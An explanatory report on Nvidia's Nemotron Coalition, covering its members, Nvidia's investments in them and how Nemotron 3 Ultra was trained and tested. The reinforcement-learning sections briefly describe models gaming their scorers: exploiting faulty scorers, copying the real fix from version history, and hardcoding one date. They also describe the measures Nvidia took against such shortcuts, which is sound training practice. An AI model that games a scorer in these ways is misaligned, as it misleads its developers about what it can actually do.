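# Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition and the development of open frontier AI models

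## Open-weight models, and how Nvidia came to make its own

The Nemotron Coalition is a group of AI companies that contribute data, tests and expertise to language models that Nvidia, the American chip maker, trains and releases for anyone to download. Nvidia announced it on March 16, 2026 with eight founding members, including the French laboratory Mistral AI and the coding-tool company Cursor. Nemotron is Nvidia's name for its own language models and for the datasets, methods and software it publishes with them. Nvidia plans to build its Nemotron 4 family on the coalition's first joint model.

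### From weights to a working agent

An insurance company might want an AI agent to answer staff questions using the company's contracts and claims files. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools. This one would search the archive, open the right contract, find the clause and perhaps draft a letter to the customer.

The model underneath is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fixed recipe for combining them. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training sets the weights. The training software runs a passage through the model, compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token a little more likely. It repeats this across trillions of tokens.

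The result is a base model, which continues text, so the insurer could do little with it. Given "What is the notice period in this lease?", it may well produce three more questions about the lease, since questions on the internet often come in lists. Developers make the model useful through post-training. They train the same weights further on examples of instructions followed well and on automatically scored practice tasks, until the model answers the question, calls the search tool in the right format and stops when it has finished. Post-training can also specialise a model for one field, such as insurance law. It needs far less data and computing than the first stage, so a firm that cannot afford to train a base model may still be able to adapt one.

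The insurer can give the model its documents in two ways. It can post-train the model on them, which changes the weights. Or it can leave the weights alone and have the agent harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, find the relevant pages and add them to the model's input with the question. The second way is simpler and works better for files that change every day.

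Running the finished model is called inference. Every new token takes another pass of arithmetic through the weights, so the cost grows with the number of tokens. Systems of several agents can generate up to 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia* (2026), because they keep resending their history, tool outputs and reasoning steps. The insurer pays for inference every working day, although somebody else paid for the original training.

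### Renting a model or downloading one

The insurer can rent access to a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. The developer keeps the weights private and charges by the token for text that the insurer's software sends and receives over the internet. This is the quick way to start, and usually the way to get the most capable models. The drawbacks are mostly about control. Claims files pass through another company's machines, the insurer can adapt the model only as far as the developer allows, and the developer may raise the price or retire the version the insurer built its agent around.

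With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file itself. (The training data and code may stay private, which is why "open-weight" is a weaker term than "open-source", though companies often use the two interchangeably.) The insurer can then run the model on its own servers, post-train it, and keep the same version for as long as it likes. But a model with 120 billion parameters fills about 240 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and still 60 gigabytes at half a byte, which is too much for an ordinary office computer. The insurer therefore has to buy or rent suitable chips, keep them busy enough to justify the cost, and look after security. Alternatively, a hosting firm can run the model and charge for access. The insurer then goes back to using an interface to outside machines, but it can take the same model to another host if it is unhappy.

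Some organisations have already done roughly what the insurer has in mind. Nvidia's *Open Secret* describes Apriel Nemotron 15B, a fairly small model for office workflows that the software company ServiceNow made with Nvidia, using post-training data from both. UK-LLM, a project led by University College London, used the datasets and techniques to develop a reasoning model for English and Welsh.

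Developers mostly share and find such models on a website called Hugging Face. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who cofounded Nvidia and ran it until the company announced his resignation that November, made public an agreement to buy the site for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), he reported that it had more than 3 million models and 18 million users. He promised that it would keep carrying models from every builder and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it.

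### What Nvidia sells, and to whom

Nvidia earns its money from the hardware that runs models, both open and closed. Its main products are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do the arithmetic of training and inference, which it now sells largely as complete racks with other processors and networking built in. In the three months to October 25, 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, a little over twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centers. Its revenue for the whole of fiscal 2026, which ended in January, was $215.9 billion. In the longer text of the October-quarter results, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), Nvidia listed Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and the specialist AI cloud CoreWeave among those running its newest racks, and Meta as planning to install more of them.

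On Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), management split the data center customers into two groups. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. The other group covers specialist AI clouds, industrial firms, other enterprises and national projects. An insurer that downloads a model and buys its own servers would belong in this second group. Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion in the October quarter and the rest for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a machine-written summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing. Revenue from the second group had nearly tripled in a year, and the summary's growth rates imply that its share of data center revenue rose from roughly 31 percent to 44 percent. The rise has paused, however. For the July quarter, Chen (2026), in *Chart*, gave $48.7 billion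 for hyperscale and $40.3 billion for the second group, a 45 percent share for the latter. The remaining $8.2 billion of October-quarter revenue came from what Nvidia calls edge computing, which covers chips and systems for PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots and cars.

### Nemotron, and the gap it entered

Nvidia released its first Nemotron model in November 2023. It grew out of NeMo, the company's software for building custom AI models, and for some time the name meant little to people who didn't use that software.

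The best-known Nemotron models of 2025, the Llama-Nemotron family, were built on Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the weights, and Nvidia used its own datasets and training recipes to strengthen the models' reasoning. Adapting a model that another company has paid to train is a cheap way to get a good one, but it works only while that company keeps publishing good weights.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Nemotron 3, a family of models in three main sizes (Nano, Super and Ultra) for which it trained the base models itself. Nemotron 3 Super followed in March 2026, days before GTC, Nvidia's annual conference in San Jose. It has 120 billion parameters but, as a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 12 billion of them for any one token. Ultra, the largest, had not yet been released when Huang predicted in his GTC keynote that it would be "the best base model the world's ever created",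 as quoted by The Next Platform.

Super's standing at release was more modest than that. On a suite of tests from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* placed it narrowly ahead of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, and about level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small closed model from Anthropic. It scored below Qwen3.5 122B A10B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Size can't explain that difference, because the Qwen model is almost exactly the same size, with 122 billion parameters and 10 billion active.

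Meta had led open models with Llama, but The Decoder noted that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had recently signalled that future models might not be fully open. OpenAI offered GPT-OSS, but it was much weaker than the company's closed models, and Anthropic offered no open models. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, meanwhile, released nearly all of their weights for free. If the insurer had looked for the strongest model it could download in March 2026, it would quite likely have ended up with a Chinese one.

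The commercial importance of this is less clear. According to the same article, Western industry had not widely adopted the Chinese models and was moving toward closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer benchmarks also suggested that the Chinese models trailed the best Western ones by more than the older tests implied, since every developer tunes its models for the older tests. Strong American open models were certainly scarce, but there was weaker evidence that many Western customers wanted them. Nvidia evidently thought the gap worth filling, and had budgeted $26 billion over five years for open models.

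Nvidia made its alternative to the Chinese models partly with their help. In *Open Secret*, Nvidia credited Alibaba's Qwen with improving the datasets for both stages of Nemotron training, and DeepSeek's R1 with leading to its open datasets for mathematics, code and reasoning. It also drew on OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Developers of open models routinely build on one another's work, which makes the contest between countries look less clear-cut than it does in headlines.

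### The announcement of March 16, 2026

Nvidia presented the coalition at GTC as a way to build "open frontier models". A frontier model is one close to the most capable in existence, though companies also use the word loosely in marketing. Nvidia set no test for whether the coalition had reached the frontier.

The concrete part of the plan was its first project, which Nvidia described as "a base model codeveloped by Mistral AI and NVIDIA". The model would be trained on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's own computing service. The other members would contribute mainly at the next stage, providing "data, evaluations and domain expertise" for post-training and continued development. Nvidia would then share the model "with the open ecosystem" and build the Nemotron 4 family on it. The eventual users in the plan were companies like the insurer, which would post-train the model for their own industries, regions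 and needs.

Huang said in the release that open models are "the lifeblood of innovation" and that the coalition would build ones that "champion transparency, collaboration and sovereignty". By sovereignty he meant, roughly, a country's ability to build and run its own AI, which was also a theme of his keynote. He was careful not to set open models against the closed laboratories. *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, by Kari Briski, who runs generative AI software at Nvidia, quotes him as saying at a GTC session on open models: "Proprietary versus open is not a thing. It's proprietary and open." Nvidia has good reason to want both, because companies with closed models also use its hardware. Anthropic, for instance, publishes no weights and runs its models on Nvidia hardware rented through cloud providers.

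Nvidia's release defined the members' obligations loosely. Near the top, Nvidia wrote that they "will collaborate" on the model. Further down, it wrote that they "may contribute their unique expertise", then listed their "expected contributions". Nvidia gave no completion date, size or licence for the joint model, and did not explain who would decide which contributions to include.

The release ends with a legal notice of the kind that listed American companies routinely attach to product news. Nvidia says in it that many of the products described remain "in various stages" and will be offered on a "when-and-if-available ...". It adds that its statements should not be read as "a commitment, promise, or legal obligation", that development and timing remain at its "sole discretion", and that it accepts no liability for delivering late or not at all.

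## Who belongs to the coalition and what each member contributes

By December 2026, Nvidia and the press had named sixteen companies as members or partners of the coalition. Eleven are American, two are French, and Germany, India and South Korea have one each. No Chinese company belongs, and neither do OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which make the strongest closed models.

The coalition's members joined in three waves. The last column of the table lists what Nvidia or the member has publicly said the member will contribute, which may differ from what the member has actually contributed.

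| Company | Joined (2026) | Business | Country | Stated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | March | Models that generate images and video | Germany | Multimodal capabilities |
| Cursor | March | AI code editor | United States | Performance requirements and evaluation datasets |
| LangChain | March | Software for building agents | United States | Agent harness, evaluation, monitoring of agents |
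| Mistral AI | March | Language models | France | Joint development of the base model |
| Perplexity | March | AI search | United States | Model development expertise |
| Reflection AI | March | Open language models | United States | Experience in building dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | March | Language and voice models for India | India | Sovereign language AI |
| Thinking Machines Lab | March | Models, and a service for post-training them | United States | Data collaboration |
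| H Company | June | Agents that operate computers | France | None given individually |
| NAVER Cloud | June | Cloud and AI arm of the internet company Naver | South Korea | None given individually |
| Nous Research | June | Open models and agent software | United States | None given individually |
| Prime Intellect | June | Infrastructure for training models | United States | Reinforcement learning environments and infrastructure |
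| Databricks | By December | Platform for storing and analysing company data | United States | None given individually |
| CrowdStrike | By December | Cybersecurity | United States | None given individually |
| ReversingLabs | December | Detection of malware in files and software | United States | None given individually |
| Veracode | December | Testing of code for security flaws | United States | None given individually |

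### What the companies promised

The founding members' promises vary widely in firmness, and LangChain's is the most concrete. Its chief executive, Harrison Chase, said in the founding release that the company would build "the best agent harness for these models", test the models rigorously and supply tools for watching what agents do. He based this on experience with LangChain's software, which developers download more than 100 million times a month. Cursor promised performance requirements and test data. Nvidia would want these because Cursor, whose customers program with AI all day, knows which jobs the models get wrong.

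Other founders committed themselves to less. Sarvam's Pratyush Kumar said that his company would "contribute our support", and Mira Murati of Thinking Machines Lab was "keen to support" the coalition's mission. Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs praised open models and coalitions without naming anything his company would provide. (Nvidia filled the gap by listing "multimodal capabilities" for it.)

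Nvidia argued for pooling these contributions on the grounds of cost. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Nvidia executive Kari Briski as calling building frontier models "a major investment most organizations can't make alone". That is a good argument for LangChain to join, since it sells tools and has no obvious reason to train a large base model, but a weaker one for Reflection, which had raised $2 billion five months earlier to build open frontier models itself.

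Nvidia announced a second group of members, H Company, NAVER Cloud, Nous Research and Prime Intellect, on June 4, when it released Nemotron 3 Ultra. It described their contributions only collectively, as data, training environments, evaluation frameworks and domain expertise. Prime Intellect's role is the clearest, because the company specialises in reinforcement learning environments, the automatically scored tasks that models practise on during post-training. Nvidia also credited Ultra to "contributions from the Nemotron Coalition", but the announcement didn't specify which members had supplied what.

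Some of these companies were already using Nemotron when they joined, so improvements to it could also improve products they sell. Three days before Nvidia announced NAVER Cloud as a member, it reported that NAVER Cloud had early access to Ultra and was training its next model, HyperClova-X Next, with Ultra's architecture and the Nemotron datasets. NAVER Cloud wanted the model for search, maps and internal assistants. Nous Research's Hermes Agent was among the harnesses that supported the new Nemotron models. Among the founders, Perplexity was using Ultra in its search product, and Sarvam was building voice agents for public services and banks in India.

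The third wave of members consists mostly of security companies. On December 1, at a GTC event in Washington, Nvidia previewed Nemotron 4 and said that the coalition had "expanded with new cybersecurity partners". The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), named them as ReversingLabs and Veracode. Both companies plausibly hold data that a coding model could learn from, such as examples of malicious files and of code with known flaws. Coding agents also need security tests, because some of the software they write will be insecure.

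### When Databricks and CrowdStrike joined

IT之家 also named Databricks and CrowdStrike as coalition partners, alongside Mistral and Perplexity, but described only the two smaller security firms as "newly joined." This suggests that Databricks and CrowdStrike joined before December 1, though neither was a founder or part of the June group.

The best clue to the date is the open source page on Nvidia's website, which lists twelve coalition members, the eight founders and the four companies from June. The page is undated, but it includes a public statement on open weights that Nvidia signed in July 2026, so Nvidia must have edited it in July or later. CrowdStrike is not among the twelve. Its omission is probably not an oversight, because a few lines further down the page names it as a participant in a different Nvidia-backed group, the Open Secure AI Alliance.

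So both companies probably joined between July and December 1, 2026, unless Nvidia was slow to update its list. Nvidia doesn't seem to have announced either entry separately. On October 21, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) mentioned Databricks only as an early user of Kumo, Nvidia's models for tables of business data. But the post named only the coalition's European members, so Databricks may already have joined by then.

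CrowdStrike worked with Nemotron long before it joined the coalition, so its membership is easy to misdate. In January 2026, two months before the coalition existed, CrowdStrike described how its data scientists were adapting Nemotron models for security analysts. On September 1 it launched SafeMind, a pair of security models built on Nemotron. One imitates attackers and the other defends, and CrowdStrike sets them against each other so that both improve. Gibson (2026) writes in *Nvidia and CrowdStrike strengthen agentic cybersecurity frontier* that the defensive model derives from Nemotron 3 Super, while Nemotron 3 Ultra directs the agents around it. Gibson describes the partnership at some length but doesn't mention the coalition.

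SafeMind also suggests what CrowdStrike could contribute. CrowdStrike trained the models on readings from its security software, threat intelligence, analysts' notes on confirmed attacks and fifteen years of work on break-ins, as Riley (2026) reported in *CrowdStrike builds security frontier models with Nvidia and opens an AI lab*. Nvidia would struggle to collect such material itself. But CrowdStrike used it to make its own product, and neither company has said how much of it, if any, will go into Nemotron 4. Public announcements tend not to distinguish between building on Nemotron and contributing to it.

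### What membership commits a company to

Membership requires very little, as far as the published documents show. In the founding release, Nvidia wrote only that members "may contribute", and added that they would keep developing "the independent models and platforms they build". It asked for no exclusivity, so a member can train a competing model or use a competitor's model in its products.

In its announcements, Nvidia does not describe a charter, governing body, budget, minimum contribution, voting rule or procedure for leaving the coalition. An open source foundation, by contrast, normally has a written charter and a board, and often a technical committee that decides what goes into the software. Nvidia says on its open source page that it funds many such foundations and sits on their boards and technical committees. On the same page, it describes the coalition in one sentence and gives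 a list of names.

In practice this leaves Nvidia in charge. It owns the Nemotron name and the computing service on which the joint model is trained, and it controls the release schedule. Mistral presumably has a real say over the base model it is developing with Nvidia. For the other members, the arrangement looks more like a supplier's partner programme than a joint venture.

Nvidia may well have separate private contracts with each member. Cursor could hardly share evaluation data drawn from its customers' work without an agreement on who may use it and for what, and a security firm would be even more careful. If these contracts exist, they contain the binding terms, and outsiders can't tell how much they require.

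The loose structure lets a startup join without giving up its own plans, and it spares sixteen companies, several of them competitors, from a long negotiation over formal rules. But Nvidia intends to give the finished model to everyone, so a company will get the same weights whether it contributes a great deal, contributes nothing or never joins. The main advantage of membership is influence over the model. If Nvidia uses Cursor's tests to choose between two versions, it will tend to choose the one that suits Cursor's users. Members also benefit from publicity and a good relationship with the company that makes the chips.

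### Nvidia as shareholder and supplier

Nvidia has bought shares in at least seven of the sixteen companies, including six of the eight founding members. The table gives one funding round for each of the seven. The amounts are totals from all investors, because the companies have generally not disclosed how much Nvidia invested.

| Member | Round that Nvidia joined | Size of whole round | Valuation at the time |
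|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | September 2023 | More than $500 million | $43 billion |
| Perplexity | January 2024 | $73.6 million | About $520 million |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | About $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Mistral AI | September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion |
| Reflection AI | October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Cursor | November 2025 | $2.3 billion | $29.3 billion |
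| Black Forest Labs | December 2025 | $300 million | $3.25 billion |

Nvidia invested in some of these companies more than once. For example, it had backed Mistral in 2024, and it put more money into Thinking Machines in March 2026. The oldest stake in the table is in Databricks, which joined the coalition late. Databricks (2024) mentioned Nvidia's part in its funding round when the two companies announced closer technical cooperation, two years before the coalition began.

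Several members also depend on Nvidia for computing. The largest known deal is with Thinking Machines. On March 10, 2026, six days before the coalition's launch, the two companies announced that Thinking Machines would install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. As part of the agreement, Nvidia invested in the company for a second time, but neither side published the amount. Niels (2026) mentions the deal in *NVIDIA's Nemotron Coalition*, an article for the sales software company Emelia. Mistral announced in June 2025 that it would build a computing service in France with 18,000 Nvidia chips, and in October 2025 Nvidia announced plans for NAVER Cloud to install more than 60,000.

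Nvidia is also a customer of CrowdStrike, whose models it helped to build. On stage in September, Huang told CrowdStrike's chief executive that he was "my No. 1 cybersecurity provider" (Alspach, 2026, *Jensen Huang*).

Rombach described the coalition in the founding release as one "between independent partners". He was right in the legal sense, since Nvidia's known stakes are minority holdings alongside many other investors, and there is no sign that it controls any of these companies. The largest investor in Mistral's 2025 round, for example, was ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. The members run their own products and sometimes compete with Nemotron directly.

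Several members are not fully independent of Nvidia commercially, because they have taken its money and need its next generation of chips. Critics have called such investments by a supplier in its own customers circular financing. A startup in this position has reasons to accept an invitation from Nvidia whatever it thinks of Nemotron, so the signatures of eight well-known companies in March are weak evidence that they had examined the plan and found it the best way to get a good open model. LangChain and Sarvam are more useful as evidence, since neither was known to have Nvidia as a shareholder when it joined. Contributions would be better evidence still, because a member gives up more by providing data and engineers' time than by providing a quotation for a press release.

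### Members with models of their own

Some members publish open models that a customer could choose instead of Nemotron. Mistral has done so since 2023. Black Forest Labs releases weights for some of its FLUX models, but these generate images and hardly compete with a language model. In March 2026, shortly before it joined the coalition, Sarvam released two language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, both trained from scratch and aimed at Indian languages. Its earlier Sarvam-M was adapted from a Mistral model, so the two founding members had a technical connection before Nvidia brought them together.

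Thinking Machines, a coalition member, now also competes with Nvidia. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026), a post from December 1, presents the company's Inkling 2 Mini alongside Nemotron 4 Super as one of several new open models for agents that run on a user's own machine. Delgado, who works for Nvidia, was promoting a member's model on the day Nvidia previewed its own, but the post was mainly about Nvidia hardware that can run either.

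Reflection is potentially the coalition's most direct rival, because its whole business is open frontier models. If it succeeds, its best model will compete with the coalition's for the same users. Reflection may then have to decide whether to contribute a good dataset or training method to the shared model or keep it for its own.

### Cursor, a Chinese base model and a new owner

Membership does not seem to prevent a company from building on models from outside the coalition. On March 19, 2026, three days after Nvidia introduced Cursor as a founding member, Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor did not name the base model in its announcement, but a user soon noticed an identifier in its software that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

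Cursor's staff confirmed that Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, as TechCrunch reported that week. They said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into the final model, and that Cursor's further training made up the rest. Aman Sanger, one of the founders, admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that the company had access to Kimi through an authorised commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

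Other members had also built on Chinese models but, unlike Cursor, had done so openly. Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025. Prime Intellect built its INTELLECT-3 on a base model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and H Company built agents on Alibaba's Qwen. All of them needed a strong base model that they could legally modify, and many of the best were Chinese.

The episode supports Nvidia's case for a new base model. Cursor had money, skilled researchers and a close relationship with Nvidia, and it still found Kimi the better starting point in early 2026. The episode also shows that founding membership is a poor guide to which models a company will use. The published terms would not stop Cursor from choosing a Chinese base model again after Nemotron 4 comes out, if that model were better at code.

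Cursor's ownership is the harder problem because SpaceX, which has since bought the company, also owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. By early December, SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build, as DevOps.com reported that month in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build*. Cursor promised to help improve Nvidia's open models, but its owner now has its own frontier models to sell, and the Grok team would want to keep evaluation data from working programmers.

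It is unclear whether Cursor is still a member. Nvidia includes it in the list of twelve on its open source page, and neither company appears to have announced a departure. IT之家 did not name it among the partners on December 1, but the site also left out most of the other founders. No published rule covers a change in a member's ownership, so Cursor could remain on the list indefinitely without contributing anything more.

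SpaceX has some reasons to stay on good terms with Nvidia. xAI trains Grok on large numbers of Nvidia chips, and Nvidia invested in xAI in January 2026, a month before xAI became part of SpaceX. SpaceX would have to do almost nothing to remain an inactive member. For Nemotron 4, it matters more whether Cursor delivered its tests and requirements before the sale, since Nvidia could then keep using them, subject to any private agreement between the two companies.

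## How members' work goes into a shared model

Nvidia has not yet said more about how the coalition's model is made than it did in its March plan. Much more is known about how it built Nemotron 3 Ultra, the 550-billion-parameter model it released in June 2026, because it published a long technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Nemotron 4 will probably go through similar steps, although Nvidia substantially redesigned its post-training between Super and Ultra and could do so again.

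| Step | What goes in | Who supplies it, under the plan | What comes out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base training | Text, code, computing time on DGX Cloud | Mistral and Nvidia | Base model | Training becomes unstable |
| Learning from examples | Worked answers and agent sessions | Members and Nvidia | Model that follows instructions | Members keep back their best data |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with automatic scorers | Prime Intellect, other members, Nvidia | More reliable agent | Model cheats the scorer |
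| Testing | Tasks kept out of training | Cursor, LangChain, other members | Choice between versions | Test questions leak into training |
| Specialisation | A user's own data | Users | Model for one field | Model gets worse at other things |

### Training the base model

Nvidia trained Ultra's base model on 20 trillion tokens. It drew the first 15 trillion from a broad mixture, nearly half of it filtered or synthetic web text, and the last 5 trillion from a mixture chosen more for quality than variety.

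About 8 trillion tokens into Ultra's training, its prediction errors began to climb. Nvidia's engineers found that they had added up some of the weight adjustments in a shorter number format to speed up training, and the smallest adjustments were lost to rounding. They went back to an earlier saved copy and restored the longer format. At about 16 trillion tokens the errors climbed again, and the engineers never found the cause. They restarted from the copy saved at 15 trillion, began shrinking the weight adjustments immediately, and shortened the planned run. In a joint project, Mistral and Nvidia would have to agree on decisions like these while a very expensive cluster sat idle.

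Mistral has relevant experience, having built Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, more than Ultra. Nvidia compared Ultra's base model with four others, including the base version of Mistral Large 3. Ultra's base model scored higher than Mistral's on most of the tests, for example 79.1 against 67.4 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Ultra is therefore a separate model from the one Nvidia and Mistral promised in March.

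Neither company seems to have published the joint base model's size, training data or completion date, or to have announced that training is over. On December 1, IT之家 listed Mistral among the Nemotron 4 partners, which suggests that the collaboration is still going, but the article did not mention a joint base model.

### Learning from examples

Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. Members could help a great deal at this stage. Perplexity, for instance, knows what people search for and which answers satisfy them.

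Companies outside the coalition, several of them Chinese, have a more visible part in Ultra than the members do. Their AI models generated many of its training examples. MiniMax-M2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder worked through real software issues, DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out tasks in a command-line terminal, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS solved programming-contest problems. Nvidia also worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer.

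Legal rights limit which data Nvidia can use. To build one set of research sessions, it started with a public collection of more than 97,000, removed every session that relied on sources not cleared for commercial use, and kept about 21,700. A member's customer records would need at least as much checking.

Nvidia can measure whether a dataset helps by training a small model on it. When it added a group of legal datasets to a partly trained Nemotron 3 Nano, the average score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. Nvidia can't use such a test to find out what data a member withheld. CrowdStrike, for example, has a reason to withhold data, because the records behind its SafeMind models are part of what it sells. Members are most likely to contribute data that they find useful but don't depend on for their business.

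### A software repair, from task to weight update

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. This example uses an invented bug and follows the way Nvidia handled such tasks for Ultra. An open-source library calculates when insurance premiums are due. A user reports that it gave a customer who joined on January 31 a second due date of March 3 instead of the last day of February.

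The environment gives the model the user's report and a copy of the library from before the bug fix. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computer that the training software deletes afterwards. The environment also contains tests, hidden from the model, which check that January 31, 2027 leads to February 28, that January 31, 2028 leads to February 29 (2028 is a leap year), and that ordinary dates still work.

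The model now tries the task several times, and the attempts differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. In one attempt, it searches for the function that adds a month, reproduces the error, and changes the code to use the last day of the month whenever the requested day doesn't exist. In another, it writes February 28 into the code, which fixes the case in the user's report but gives the wrong answer in 2028, a leap year. Nvidia allowed its software agent up to 200 turns, each with a command and a result.

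When an attempt ends, the scorer runs the hidden tests. The attempt gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so the February 28 fix scores no better than doing nothing.

Nvidia turns the scores into weight changes with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For Ultra's general training it largely followed the version of GRPO developed for the smaller model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

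advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts, the number Nvidia used in the general stage, and four pass. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. The training software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts slightly more likely and those in failed attempts slightly less likely, in proportion to the advantage. It also limits how much a single update can change the model. After many such tasks, the model is more likely to reproduce an error before editing the code, or to account for leap years, because attempts that did so tended to pass.

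If all sixteen attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The tasks must therefore be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, and they stop being useful as it improves. For a later stage of training on contest programming, Nvidia removed every problem the model had solved in all eight tries, which left only about 3,500.

A single score for a long attempt is also crude. If the model investigates the bug sensibly for fifty turns and then makes a typing error, the failed test counts against all fifty turns. To correct for this kind of problem, Nvidia left unfinished attempts out of the update and penalised badly formed tool calls at the tokens where they occurred.

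A model could also cheat by copying the real fix, which is normally in the library's version history. To prevent this, Nvidia deleted all later changes from the sandbox's copy of the history and blocked the commands that could fetch them from the internet.

### Combining the specialists

Nvidia trained more than ten specialist models for Ultra, including the one trained on software repairs and others for areas such as search, office work and safety. It then used them as teachers for the model it released.

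It did this with multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The general model, or student, attempts a task, and the specialist for that task, or teacher, calculates the probability it would have given each token the student wrote. The training signal for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives a token 60 percent probability and the student gives it 30 percent, the signal is about +0.69, and training makes the student more likely to produce that token. The student gets a signal for every token, whereas the hidden tests give it one score for the whole attempt.

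The method worked well for software. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, the student's score rose from 65.8 to 71.7 after two rounds, compared with 72.5 for the specialist. The method worked much less well on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, where the student closed about 17 percent of the gap.

Nvidia also found that it could not simply merge specialists that had learned from different examples. On GDPval, a test of office work, the student scored 35.3 without preparation and 46.7 when it first trained briefly on examples from the teacher's training data. The teacher scored 49.5. A coalition member that gave Nvidia a finished specialist model without its training data might therefore be contributing much less than it seemed.

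### Prime Intellect's 2,500 environments

The premium bug would be one task among many in a software environment. Prime Intellect (2026) offered the coalition its Environments Hub, a public collection of more than 2,500 environments from over 400 contributors. Their subjects include programming, web browsing, financial data, cybersecurity and robot simulation. The company also offered its sandboxes and a software library called verifiers, which developers use to write environments and scorers.

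Nvidia can use at least some of this without much conversion work. In March, Prime Intellect's *Leveraging NVIDIA to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* (2026) already reported that environments from NeMo Gym, Nvidia's toolkit, fit directly into verifiers, and that verifiers worked with Nvidia's training software. The sandboxes could be just as valuable. In its general stage, Nvidia collected 8,192 attempts for every update, sixteen at each of 512 tasks, and each attempt that runs code needs its own machine. Sandbox and tool-calling faults caused 36 percent of the software failures in Ultra's reinforcement learning.

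The figure of 2,500 is a poor measure of the contribution's value. An environment may contain a few easy questions or thousands of hard ones, and one with a faulty scorer is worse than none because the model learns to exploit the fault. Adding environments can also make training less effective. Nvidia noticed that as the number of environments grew, each batch included only a few tasks per subject and the model learned less about each subject, which is why it trained specialists.

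Prime Intellect joined only on the day Nvidia released Ultra, and did not claim that Nvidia had trained Ultra on its environments. It presented the environments largely as a way for users to specialise Nemotron, which it also sells as a service. With each Nemotron release, it promised to publish everything it contributes, so Nvidia's competitors will be able to train on the same tasks.

### What Cursor's tests and LangChain's harness add

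One of the performance requirements Cursor promised might be that the model can rename a function throughout a large program without breaking anything. An evaluation dataset turns this requirement into scored tasks, which Nvidia can use to compare two versions of a model on work that programmers ask for.

Private tests like Cursor's are valuable partly because public ones leak. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having become more capable. Nvidia took precautions with Ultra, but some of its methods come close to training on test material. It generated practice questions from the training portions of public benchmarks and kept the test portions out. In one trial, adding these questions raised a base model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the style of question.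 Nvidia also drew tasks for terminal use from several collections that included SWE-bench, and later graded Ultra on SWE-Bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench's test questions. SWE-bench has a separate training portion, so there may have been no leak, but in describing those tasks Nvidia did not specify which portion it had used.

The technical report's best safeguard against overfitting to tests is a pair of agent benchmarks, PinchBench and ProfBench, that Nvidia did not use during development and ran once on the finished model. Cursor's data could serve the same purpose if Nvidia keeps it out of training and rarely looks at the scores, because each time developers choose a version by its result on a test, they fit the model a little more closely to that test. Nvidia might reasonably prefer to use Cursor's tasks for training, but then it would need other tasks for the final evaluation.

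LangChain's part is the harness. Harnesses differ in how they offer tools to the model. In one, the model edits a file by giving the old text and the new text, and in another by typing commands. A model trained in only one may send badly formed requests in the other, so Nvidia trained Ultra in at least two harnesses for each type of task. If LangChain supplies its own harness early enough, Nvidia can include it in training, and LangChain's customers get a model already trained to use their tools.

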